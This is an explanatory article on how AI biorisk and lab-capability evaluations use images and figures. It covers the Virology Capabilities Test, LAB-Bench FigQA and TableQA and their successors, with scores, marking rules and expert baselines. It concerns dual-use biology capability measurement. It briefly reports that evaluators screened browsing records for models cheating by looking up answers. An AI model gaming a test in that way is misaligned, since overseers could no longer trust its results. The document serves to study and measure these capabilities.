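# Image and figure questions in AI evaluations of laboratory practice

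## What do laboratory image questions ask, and why are they used in safety evaluations?

Laboratory image questions pair a picture from laboratory work with a written problem. The picture may show a stained gel, a dish of bacteria, cells under a microscope, a piece of equipment or a chart of results. Researchers use these questions to measure how well an AI model can help with practical biology, and AI developers and government institutes include them in assessments of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Only a vision-language model, also called a multimodal model, can receive the whole question, because it takes both images and text as input.

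Many of these questions concern troubleshooting, which means finding out why an experiment failed and what to change. A typical question describes a procedure, shows a picture of the result and asks for the most likely fault. An experienced biologist can sometimes identify the fault from the description alone, and a model may be able to do the same, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the picture.

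### The kinds of image

To make a gel image, a scientist loads DNA or protein into a slab of jelly and runs an electric current through it. Small molecules travel further than large ones, so molecules of one size form a band. Each sample has its own lane, and another lane, the marker or ladder, holds fragments of known size for comparison. The scientist reads how many bands a lane holds, how far each has travelled and how strong it looks. A smear in place of a band means a mixture of many sizes, which is a problem if the DNA should be intact but normal if a technician has deliberately broken it up for sequencing. *GelInsight* (Bautista, Mehrab-Mohseni and colleagues, 2026) describes image-analysis software for this task.

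In a Western blot, a scientist transfers proteins from a gel to a membrane and adds an antibody that binds one of them, so that only this protein shows up. The strength of the bands matters most. A faint band can mean that the cells made little of the protein or that less sample went into that lane, so scientists compare it with a second protein whose amount should stay constant.

Researchers use plates to count bacteria and viruses. On a colony plate, each visible dot has usually grown from one bacterium. On a plaque plate, bacteria cover the whole dish, and researchers count the holes in that layer. Givelet, von Schönberg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying phage-host dynamics using droplet microfluidics*, explain how the holes form when the virus is a bacteriophage, which infects only bacteria. A phage enters a bacterium in a thin layer of soft agar, multiplies and bursts it, and the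 offspring infect neighbouring bacteria until a clear circle, called a plaque, appears. The method needs bacteria that grow densely enough and phages that release enough offspring, so a plate without plaques does not prove that the sample held no phage.

Microscopy covers several techniques that produce very different pictures. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Microscopic Plant Image Understanding* (2026) uses 5,410 images from light, fluorescence and electron microscopy. A scientist may use a micrograph to judge the number of cells, their shape, how much of the dish they cover, or whether the culture is contaminated. Some features, such as a fold in the tissue, an air bubble or leftover stain, come from the preparation, and someone who does not know how the sample was prepared can easily mistake them for biological features.

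A photograph of equipment shows how an experiment was set up, while the other images show a result. It might show the volume on a pipette's dial, how tubes are placed in a centrifuge, or how the leads are connected to a gel tank. If the leads are swapped, the DNA runs backwards out of the gel, and the reader can see the cause in a photograph of the tank but not in the image of the empty gel.

Data figures, such as bar charts, growth curves and scatter plots, come from papers or analysis software. The reader has to match a colour to a legend, follow a point to an axis and notice whether that axis is logarithmic. LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology research tasks, includes questions about such figures.

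Test sets cover these kinds unevenly. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 questions that professional scientists wrote around working laboratory images. Blots and gels make up 14.3% of the questions, and counting and quantification, which includes colony and plaque images, makes up another 14.3%. Most of the rest are about flow cytometry plots, plasmid maps, evolutionary trees and molecular structures. None of the named categories covers photographs of equipment.

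### Seeing, interpreting and deciding

One image question can combine three steps. The model has to see a feature (a band at a certain height in lane 4), interpret it (the fragment is about 700 base pairs long) and decide what went wrong or what to do next. Getting a count, lane or value wrong is a perception error. An interpretation error occurs when the model sees the feature correctly but gets its meaning wrong.

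Uncut plasmid DNA is an example of the second kind. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and an intact preparation often shows two or three bands because tightly coiled, relaxed and broken rings travel at different speeds. A model may count the bands correctly but wrongly conclude that the sample is contaminated, and a scientist who follows its advice will purify a clean sample again and see the same bands.

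Reading an image can involve several steps. Lau and colleagues list finding the relevant part of the image, extracting the right label or value, separating signal from noise, and comparing one element with another. They note that a model can recognise the type of image and understand the biology but still fail at any one of these steps. Because their test marks only the final answer, a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which step failed.

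A question tests troubleshooting only if it includes the third step, choosing what to do next, which many image tests leave out. VIALS tests what an image means and leaves the choice of what to do next to future benchmarks. *MicroVQA* (2025), a set of 1,042 microscopy questions, goes further, with separate categories for expert visual understanding, proposing a hypothesis and proposing an experiment. The first category combines seeing with interpreting, because the model must consider how the sample was prepared when it looks for anomalies.

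Bautista and colleagues found that in gels with less than 1% agarose (the jelly), fragments shorter than 1,000 base pairs lie close together, and their software missed some bands altogether. Suppose a scientist expects two fragments, of 500 and 600 base pairs, but the image shows one thick band. A model that reports one band has described the image correctly. To complete all three steps, it must also interpret the thick band as possibly two fragments that the gel failed to separate, and then advise using a denser gel before anyone repeats the experiment.

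### A band on a DNA gel

On a DNA gel, fragment size falls roughly exponentially with distance: equal steps down the gel divide the size by equal factors. Suppose the 1,000 base-pair marker lies 30 mm from the well and the 500 base-pair marker lies at 40 mm. The size halves over 10 mm, so for a band at distance d (in mm)

size = 1,000 × 2^(−(d − 30)/10).

A band at 35 mm has travelled half of that interval, so its size is 1,000 × 2^(−0.5), or about 707 base pairs. A reader who places the same band at 37 mm gets 1,000 × 2^(−0.7), or about 616 base pairs.

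A misread band can lead to bad advice even when the reasoning is sound. For example, a student has put a gene for a fluorescent protein into a plasmid, but the bacteria that carry it stay dark. She copies the gene out of the plasmid and runs the product on a gel. The intact gene would give a fragment of 700 base pairs, and a damaged copy that has lost 85 base pairs would give 615. A reading of 707 means the gene is intact and the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in a missing chemical that should have switched the gene on. A reading of 616 suggests the gene is damaged, so the sensible advice is to throw the plasmid away and build it again. If 616 is a misreading of an intact gene, the student will spend a week or so rebuilding the plasmid, and the new bacteria will still be dark.

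The 2 mm slip changes the estimated size by 13%, and a 1 mm slip changes it by about 7%, anywhere on the gel where the exponential rule holds. Bautista and colleagues report average errors below 5 to 10% for most bands when their software sized known fragments on a 1% agarose gel. A reading that is 1 mm off is about as accurate as dedicated software, and one that is 2 mm off is less accurate.

An interpretation error can have a similar effect. A model that places the band correctly at 35 mm but treats the scale as linear will answer 750. *Barcoding of Plant Viruses with Circular Single-Stranded DNA* limits the exponential rule to the central part of a gel and recommends an S-shaped curve for the whole gel. It reports sizing errors below 3% with that curve and suitable markers.

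### A plaque count

Errors in counting phage plaques affect the final result more simply. *Stability of magistral phage preparations before therapeutic application* states the usual assumption that each plaque arises from a single phage particle. The concentration of the original sample is then the number of plaques times the dilution factor, divided by the volume plated.

Suppose a technician dilutes a phage stock a million-fold, spreads 0.1 mL on a plate and gets 60 plaques. The stock holds 60 × 1,000,000 / 0.1, or 600 million plaque-forming units per mL. If a model overlooks 12 plaques because they touch their neighbours, it counts 48 and reports 480 million, which is 20% too low. Counts of this size vary by about 8 between repeat plates through chance alone, so the miscount is larger than the ordinary variation. If the technician relies on the model's figure to prepare 10 million units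 per mL, they will dilute the stock 48-fold instead of 60-fold and get 12.5 million.

A small counting error may not matter much, but misreading the dilution on the dish's label does. If the model misreads it by a factor of ten, its answer is wrong by the same factor, even with a perfect count. Small counting errors can also matter near a threshold. *Isolation and characterization of ɸEcM-vB1 bacteriophage targeting multidrug-resistant Escherichia coli* includes only plates with 30 to 300 plaques in its counts. Under such a rule, a model that reads 33 plaques as 28 would reject a usable plate and advise repeating the test with less dilution instead of calculating the concentration.

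### Answer formats and guessing

A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options and one right answer succeeds 25% of the time. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) explain in *LABBench2* that the original LAB-Bench used multiple choice because it is easy to grade. They have since moved the figure questions to free-text answers. The options also determine how carefully a model has to look at the image. If the student's gel question offered 300, 700, 1,500 and 3,000 base pairs, a model that read the band as 616 would choose 700 and get full credit. If 615 were also an option, the model would choose that and get the question wrong.

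A multiple-response question gives a list of statements, and the model must select every true one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the version common in biological risk testing, which has four to ten statements per question and gives credit only if the model selects exactly the correct set. Flipping a coin for each of n statements has a 1 in 2^n chance of success, which is 6.25% for four statements and about 0.1% for ten.

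Under this strict rule, a low score can hide a good deal of knowledge. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get 66% of four-statement questions right but only 35% of ten-statement questions. The low guessing rate also applies only to a model that knows nothing. If a model can judge every statement but one from the text, and needs the picture for the last, it still has a 50% chance of getting the question right without the picture.

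In an open-response question, the model writes its own answer and a grader compares it with a reference. Blind guessing almost never succeeds when the answer is a fragment size or a count of 60 plaques. It succeeds more often when few answers are plausible (how many bands are in lane 4?), and half the time when the answer is yes or no. However, open responses are harder to grade. Lau and colleagues use a second language model as the grader and found that it agreed with human experts on 99.9% of 4,685 responses. They also give the grader an acceptable range when experts consider several answers correct. The width of that range can decide whether an answer is marked correct. If the reference is 707, a reading of 616 is wrong with a 10% margin but right with a 15% margin.

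### Why developers and evaluators include them

Written protocols leave a lot out. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a virologist at the organisation, which works on preventing pandemics, recalls that doctoral students got past failed experiments by showing more experienced colleagues pictures of their cells or gels and discussing what to do next. Know-how that people pass on in this way and seldom write down is called tacit knowledge. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) includes in it the subtle visual cues from which a scientist recognises that a reaction is ready. If a lack of tacit knowledge has kept untrained people from dangerous work, a model that can stand in for the experienced colleague weakens that barrier, and a test of textbook facts would not detect the change.

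The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, gives a similar reason for going beyond factual questions. The institute says that knowledge alone is far from sufficient for the kind of support a PhD researcher gives, so it also tests how well models write protocols and troubleshoot laboratory work. One developer's report, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), combines LAB-Bench tasks with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, many of which include an image.

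Such tests rarely need dangerous material, because the help is dual-use, meaning that the same advice serves benign and harmful work. Someone who learns from a model why a blot is blank can use that lesson in vaccine research or in harmful work. SecureBio makes this point about its own virology questions, which cover standard methods that scientists use every day for beneficial research. The score does not measure hazard as such. An evaluator can thus learn something about risk without publishing instructions for causing harm, but a high score does not show whether the model's users are students or would-be attackers.

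The importance of tacit knowledge is disputed. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in a real laboratory with eight participants, some with access to its model Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no benefit from the model, but the internet-only group did surprisingly well, which suggested to the company that tacit knowledge may be a smaller obstacle than many people think. The evidence for this is weak because the study was tiny and the protocols were basic.

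Another objection, from Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, is that question tests generally do not measure the part of tacit knowledge that is physical skill and comes only from practice. An image question can test whether a model recognises a badly loaded gel, but not whether anybody can load one. Ho and Berg conclude that a poor benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good score is hard to interpret. A poor score on image questions may be a less reliable sign, because a person at the bench can look at the gel, type "one band, slightly below the 1,000 marker" and get useful advice from a model that reads images badly or cannot take them at all.

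## How does the Virology Capabilities Test use images, and how do models score on it?

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks dangerous capabilities, quotes Anthropic as saying that the major AI developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. About two thirds of the questions have an image. A headline score combines these with the text-only questions, so it doesn't measure how much the images helped a model.

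### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. They had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. SecureBio reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of experts as 57.

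Other virologists then reviewed and edited each question, with neither writer nor reviewer knowing who the other was. Next, people without virology training tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, fewer than two-thirds of those submitted. Of these, 221 have an image and 101 do not. The test covers virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. It leaves out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

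SecureBio wanted questions that mattered in the laboratory, that a web search could not answer and that other experts had checked. In its account, SecureBio does not mention checking whether each question needed its image. For example, a question about bacteriophages might include a photograph of a plate with no plaques and say that the technician used a bacterial culture that had stood on the bench for a week. A phage researcher would suspect the old culture before looking at the plate. If a non-expert could not find that answer online, the question would pass every filter even though the photograph added nothing.

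The question set has also changed. Reflection AI describes a July 2026 edition, VCT-V2, with 279 questions, of which 172 (62%) require images, down from 69% in the earlier edition. A score from late 2026 may therefore be based on different questions from a 2025 score, even if the developer uses the same name for the test.

### The marking rule

People can answer VCT questions in their own words or by choosing from a list. Reflection AI used the multiple-response format, which it calls the recommended version. The score is the share of questions for which the model's selection is exactly correct.

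Ordinary multiple-choice questions are much easier than multiple-response questions for someone with the same knowledge. Ruling out three of four options reveals the answer to an ordinary question, but ruling out three statements in a multiple-response question doesn't show whether the fourth is true. Suppose a virologist judges any single statement correctly 78% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of one another. On multiple-response questions with six statements, she gets about 22% (0.78⁶) completely right. On ordinary four-option questions, where she picks the option that looks true and guesses if several or none do, she gets about 58% right. A VCT score of 44% can therefore reflect more knowledge than a score of 58% on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

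The rule also widens the gaps between models' scores. On six-statement questions, a model that judges 87% of statements correctly scores about 43%, and one that judges 94% correctly scores about 69%. A difference of seven percentage points in single judgements becomes a difference of 26 points in the score.

Small technical choices in marking can also affect scores. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which caused its software to treat a clear answer as missing. The company now removes the dollar sign before marking. It gives no credit to an answer that breaks off before the model selects an option.

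### The expert baseline and the 2025 scores

For the expert baseline, SecureBio asked virologists which areas they knew best and gave each of them questions from those areas. Although they could use the internet, they averaged only 22.1%, which was still far better than chance.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Each expert had answered only part of the test, so SecureBio also compared each model with each expert on the questions that expert had received. o3 beat 94% of the virologists in this comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked at the 81st percentile and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the 75th. Although the experts' average score was low, roughly a quarter of them matched or beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their own subjects.

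SecureBio also tested older models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, beat the median expert. Models had therefore reached that level about a year before there was a test that could show it. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had gone from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

### Scores in 2026

The developers' later reports show further gains. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports 54% for Grok 4.20 and 55% for the older Grok 4, compared with a human expert baseline of 22%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published later that year, reports 65.5% for Grok 4.5 and 67.4% for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.6's score is the highest in the table below and about three times the expert baseline.

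Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a summary by an outside reader, gives the model's VCT score as 57.4%, up from 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Who answered | Accuracy | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on questions from their own fields | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
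| o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | *Section 2* |
| Grok 4.20 | 54% | xAI |
| Grok 4 | 55% | xAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | *Section 2* |
| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | xAI |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | xAI |

Anthropic has kept using the test since then, and its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists it among the evaluations for the company's CB-1 threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. In its October 2026 summary of newer models, Anthropic (2026) compares results on automated CB-1 tests without giving scores, saying, for example, that Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to Claude Opus 5.5 on three of them.

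Small differences in the table mean little, because chance in the choice of questions alone gives a margin of about 5 percentage points either way for a score near 67% on 322 questions. The difference between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 is six questions, and xAI calls it a small uptick. The 13-point difference between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 is well outside that margin, if xAI used the same questions and marking both times. xAI's card for Grok 4.6 describes the problems as multimodal but does not state the number of questions, the answer format or what tools, if any, the model had for this test.

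How evaluators treat refusals can change a score far more. In a test of an unreleased model, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of two related question sets, on human pathogens and molecular biology. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right. It scores 36% if the evaluator marks refusals as wrong, as Reflection AI does on the VCT, and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out. The second figure may be too high, because the refused questions could be harder than the rest. xAI avoided much of the problem by testing both Grok models without the safeguards it uses in its products.

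xAI also has an internal "Biosecurity VCT", on which Grok 4.6 scored 47.8%. That set mixes questions the model should answer with questions it should refuse and reports one overall accuracy, so the figure is not comparable with the 67.4%.

Some developers use only the text-only questions. Reflection AI did this for its own model and twelve others, and Meta did it in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. On their own, these results don't measure how well models interpret images, but they are useful when compared with scores on the full test.

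### What a total score reveals about the image questions

A model's overall score sets a lower limit on how many image questions it got right, because 221 of the original 322 questions include an image and only 101 are text-only. On these questions, o3's 43.8% corresponds to 141 correct answers, so it got at least 40 image questions right, or 18% of them. If Grok 4.6 faced the same 322 questions, its 67.4% corresponds to 217 correct answers, including at least 116 image questions, or 52%. A model that answered every text-only question correctly and failed every image question would score 31%, which is still above the expert baseline.

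A model may get an image question right without using the image, and xAI's April card contains a hint that this happens. The card also reports scores on FigQA, the part of LAB-Bench that tests the reading of figures from biology papers. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, the FigQA score rose from 29% to 66%, which xAI credits to the newer model's multimodal training, while the VCT score moved from 55% to 54%. If reading the images had been a major obstacle on the VCT, such a large improvement should have raised that score too.

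The evidence is at most suggestive. Most figures in papers are charts and diagrams, and a model could learn to read those without getting better at reading laboratory photographs. Grok 4.20 may also have become worse at some text questions while improving on image questions, or xAI may have run the test without images. Only separate scores for text and image questions, or a test with the images removed, could show which explanation is right.

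### OpenAI's 350 questions

OpenAI uses a related question set from SecureBio, which it calls Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as 350 questions fully held out from training. The VCT has only 322 questions, so at least 28 of the 350 are not in it. In 2026, OpenAI still listed the test among the biological evaluations for *GPT-5.5 Instant*.

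The models in the 2025 evaluation could browse the web, so they might find the answers instead of working them out. OpenAI therefore blocked a list of websites, ran a classifier over the browsing records to flag cheating, and had people review each flagged case. All the models scored above the average human baseline of 40%, and o3 scored highest. One of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, takes only text as input, which the company notes limits its use in laboratory work that depends on seeing.

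The 40% human baseline is nearly twice the 22.1% on the VCT. OpenAI does not explain in the card how it obtained the 40%, so any explanation of the gap is partly a guess. The questions may be easier, or the people who answered them may have been more experienced or had more time. The format alone could also account for the gap. OpenAI labels the test "MCQ" (multiple-choice questions), and the virologist in the earlier example scored 22% on six-statement multiple-response questions but 58% on ordinary multiple choice. On four-option questions, people who know 20% of the answers and guess the rest would average 40%.

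But the "multiple choice" label does not prove that the questions have only one right answer. xAI also describes the VCT as multiple choice, and reports its scores alongside the 22% baseline. Until OpenAI publishes the marking rule, we can't directly compare scores on the VCT and Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology, or conclude that one group of experts was better than the other.

### Why do the experts score so low?

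Specialists did worse on the test than SecureBio expected. The answer key for each question records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve the problem. SecureBio therefore thinks individual experts are worse than expected at finding the consensus, while leading models are good at it. Its explanation is that the models have absorbed the views of many specialists from scattered papers, online forums and patents, an effect it compares to the wisdom of the crowd.

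Pooling experts' answers can raise scores substantially. If three virologists each judge 78% of statements correctly, make independent mistakes, and vote on every statement, the majority is right about 88% of the time. On six-statement questions, the group would score about 45%, slightly better than o3. Five voters would score about 63%. Real experts share some of their training and mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller.

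OpenAI has measured something similar on two other troubleshooting tests, though not on the VCT. On 108 open-response questions about faulty protocols, the median score among its PhD scientists was 42%, and the expert consensus scored 54%. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the consensus scored 80%. Every model OpenAI ran on the second test scored between 63% and 80%, which fits SecureBio's explanation quite well. On the first test, however, the models scored below the median expert, so they do not always capture what a group of specialists knows.

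The experts' low score comes partly from how SecureBio chose the questions. AI Frontiers reports that many were inspired by niche practical problems from the contributors' own experiments. A virologist may know a method well but never have seen the particular fault that a colleague elsewhere spent months on. The experts also named their own areas of expertise, which can be broad. xAI similarly says in its April card that human baselines from earlier work probably underestimate experts who have direct experience with the subject of a question.

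The 22.1% score is a fair estimate of how well a virologist working alone answers difficult questions from roughly the right field. It is a much weaker guide to how well a colleague who has seen the same fault before would do, and a researcher would normally ask such a colleague.

If SecureBio is right about the consensus, the models' advantage comes mainly from text. A model can learn from papers and forums what most specialists think when a culture dies or a plate stays blank, but not what the particular photograph in a test question shows.

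### Disagreements with the answer key

While running the test, SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. It does not say whether the key was wrong or the models shared a mistake. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so agreement among five models is weaker evidence against the key than agreement among five virologists who worked independently.

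Some disagreements have no clear right answer. Suppose a question shows a phage plate with very small plaques and asks which changes would make them larger, and one statement suggests adding calcium to the agar. Some phages need calcium to attach to bacteria and others do not, so a scientist's answer may depend on which phage she works with. Under the marking rule, an otherwise perfect answer scores zero if one such statement is marked wrong.

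The rule also magnifies the effect of errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong about 2% of statements, and the errors are spread at random over six-statement questions, about 11% of questions will contain an error, and a model that knew everything would score about 89%. SecureBio has reported only a few consistent disagreements, so the real error rate may be much lower.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, even if there are only a few. Suppose ten of the 322 questions have a faulty key and a model answers all ten correctly. Those ten would make up about 6% of the answers marked wrong at o3's score, about 10% at Grok 4.6's score, and almost a third for a model that scores 90%. An evaluator trying to find out what the best model still can't do would spend much of their time looking at mistakes in the test.

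SecureBio asks how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. Some image questions have answers that are easy to check. If a model's answer differs from the key on the size of a DNA fragment, a laboratory can sequence the fragment, and anyone can recount the plaques in a photograph. Questions about what a researcher should do next are harder to settle. A second panel of virologists would only produce another consensus, so somebody would have to run the experiment both ways.

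## How well do models read data figures from published papers?

Questions about published figures avoid most disputes over the answer key, because anyone with the paper can check the height of a bar or the order of two curves. Models also don't have to give advice, only read the figure correctly. The usual tests are FigQA for figures and TableQA for tables, both from the 2024 benchmark LAB-Bench, and their 2026 successors, FigQA2 and TableQA2. On the newer tests, the best models read tables almost perfectly but got about a third of the figure questions wrong, even when they were given the figure.

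### FigQA and TableQA in 2024

*LAB-Bench*, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. In two of them, FigQA and TableQA, the model receives the figure or table as an image.

FutureHouse describes many FigQA questions as "multi-hop", meaning that the model has to find and combine several elements of one figure. Suppose panel A shows the growth of four bacterial strains, and panel B shows the same strains after a researcher added a bacteriophage. To work out how much the phage reduced the growth of the fastest-growing strain after six hours, the model has to pick the steepest curve in panel A, match its colour to a strain in the legend, read the value at six hours, find the same strain in panel B and read the value there. If it gets each of the five steps right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it answers 59% of such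 questions correctly. At 95% per step, it answers 77% correctly.

In FutureHouse's 2024 tests, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance on FigQA, while people did well. Tables were easier for the models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat people in precision on TableQA. Precision is the share of attempted questions that a model answers correctly. A model that attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right has a precision of 75%, although it solved fewer than half of the 100.

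The comparison favoured people somewhat, because they could use any tool except an AI chatbot and the models had no tools. FutureHouse warns that the multiple-choice format may have helped the models by letting them rule out unlikely options.

### FigQA scores in 2026

By 2026, the best reported score without tools was around the human level. *Section 6*, an outside reader's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 79.7% on FigQA, compared with 77.0% for human experts and 58.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. With image-processing tools, Mythos Preview scored 89.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 75.1%. xAI reported 66% for Grok 4.20, which is between the two Claude models' scores without tools.

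Mythos Preview's lead over the experts is too small to mean much. Even a 300-question test would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way from the choice of questions alone. Mythos Preview's 21-point lead over Opus 4.6 is more informative, because Anthropic reran both models with the same new setup. Anthropic had replaced the AI grader after the old one failed on some answers because of their formatting, so FigQA scores from earlier system cards may be slightly off.

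Some of the progress since 2024 may come from models having trained on the questions. FutureHouse published 80% of LAB-Bench and kept 20% private so that it could detect this. A developer that reports only a score on the public questions can't rule it out.

Anthropic lists FigQA under general multimodal skills in its Opus 4.6 system card, separately from the biological risk evaluations, which include a multimodal virology test. This seems right, since a model could do well on FigQA without being able to help with hands-on laboratory work.

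### How FigQA2 and TableQA2 work

For LABBench2, biologists who had a PhD or were working towards one wrote 101 new open-response questions about figures and 100 about tables. Each question comes in three modes:

- In image mode, the model receives the question and an image of the figure or table.
- In PDF mode, it receives the question and the whole paper, and has to find the right figure or table itself.
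- In retrieval mode, it receives only the question and has to find the paper too.

Laurent and colleagues added retrieval because they consider it essential to research, and they kept the other modes to show when retrieval limits a model's performance. The difference between image and PDF mode indicates how much performance a model loses by having to locate the figure within the paper, and the difference between PDF and retrieval mode indicates the loss from having to find the paper.

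The question writers had to make sure that the answer appeared only in the figure, not in the main text or another paper. Other experts then checked both the answers and whether each question contained enough detail to identify the paper.

This rule prevents a model from finding the answer in a sentence elsewhere in the paper, but the model can still guess from general knowledge. If a figure shows how the amount of a heat-shock protein changes when a researcher warms the cells, a model trained on some biology will answer that it rises, and will usually be right without using the figure.

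Retrieval mode can help measure such guessing. In this mode, a model without a search tool has only the question, so the test roughly measures how well it does without the image. If a model scored 56% with the image and 10% with the question alone, the image would account for 46 points. This comparison would not work for a model with a search tool, because it could look up the paper.

### Where the models lose points

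The highest scores on the leaderboard of Laurent and colleagues are as follows.

| What the model receives | Best score on figures | Best score on tables |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the figure or table | 66.3% (GPT-5.2) | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| PDF of the whole paper | 64.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Question only | 42.6% (GPT-5.2) | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

Laurent and colleagues call the models' ability to read a figure or table on its own impressive, and see finding the right paper and figure as the main weakness. The table scores support the first claim well, but the figure scores support it less well, since GPT-5.2 answered 67 of the 101 questions correctly when it was given the image directly.

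GPT-5.2 answered two fewer of the 101 questions correctly when it had to find the figure in the PDF than when it was given the figure, a difference indistinguishable from zero. This does not quite prove that locating a figure is easy, because the PDF also contains the surrounding text, which can explain an abbreviation or a treatment and may have made up for some figures that the model failed to find.

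GPT-5.2's score fell by another 22 questions when it was not given the paper, far more than chance would explain. Its results on LitQA3, another part of LABBench2, suggest that failing to find the paper accounts for only part of this drop. LitQA3 questions can be answered only by finding a particular paper and reading its text, and GPT-5.2 got 81.5% of them right with tools. If it found the papers behind the figure questions at that rate, and then read them as well as it reads a supplied PDF, it would answer about 52% correctly, or 53 questions, rather than the 43 it did.

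The estimate is rough, because the two sets use different questions. The right paper may be harder to find for figure questions, because the question writers chose facts that the text does not mention. A model may also find the paper but receive only its text from the search tool, without the figures. Laurent and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, saying that models have become better at finding papers but that getting the information out of them is still a major bottleneck.

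Questions about supplementary files are even harder for models, with a best score of 36.8%. Laurent and colleagues think this is largely because the file types vary so much. The low score matters for laboratory images because researchers often put their uncropped gels and blots in these files.

FigQA2 uses retrieval mode by default, so a score reported without its mode may reflect a very different task from FigQA. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 42.6% when it had to find a paper and write its own answer, while Mythos Preview scored 79.7% when it was given the figure.

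### Tools and differences between models

GPT-5.2's 66.3% in image mode probably comes from a run with tools, not from reading each image directly in one pass. Its reference score on the same images without tools is 56.4%, or 57 questions correct. The leaderboard has ten runs from five models in this mode, which suggests one run with tools and one without for each model, and the higher score would then come from the run with tools. The tools were mainly web search and code execution. The runs with tools also used a high reasoning setting, so the ten-point difference can't be attributed to the tools alone.

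*TableQA2 (pdf)*, a results page from Edison Scientific, where most of the LABBench2 team works, gives both scores for each model on tables in PDF mode.

| Model | Without tools | With tools and high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 82% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 85% |

With tools, the three models that scored lowest without them gained seven to ten points, and the other two gained nothing. All five models' scores with tools were within eight points of one another. On 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the order of the models with tools is not reliable.

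Tables are easier to read than figures because the values are printed, so the model only has to find the right row and column and copy the number. In a figure, the model often has to estimate the value from a position, and a logarithmic axis can mislead it in the same way as the spacing of bands on a DNA gel.

### A second run with different software

Inspect Evals, the AI Security Institute's public catalogue of AI tests, lists the benchmark by Laurent and colleagues as an external project, with code maintained by Generality Labs. In a June 2026 run with this code, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the figure images without tools, compared with 56.4% in the original paper. The difference amounts to four questions and is smaller than the standard error of five percentage points. The second run therefore supports the original result, but it used the same questions and answer key, so any mistakes in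 them would affect both scores.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers in this run, and it may refuse to mark some of them. The software leaves unmarked answers out of the score instead of counting them as wrong. On LitQA3, the grader left nine of 168 answers unmarked, and GPT-5.2 scored 79.9% on the rest. It would have scored 75.6% if those nine had counted as wrong. The notes on the run mention no unmarked answers for the figure questions.

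GPT-5.2 declined to answer about 40% of the 14 DNA cloning questions for biosecurity reasons, which lowered its score on that part of the benchmark.

### Newer models and specialised charts

The newest model in the LABBench2 leaderboard's overall ranking is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. More recent models may well read figures better. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives results for Chartography, the company's test of specialised professional charts such as Kaplan–Meier curves, which show how many patients are still alive over time.

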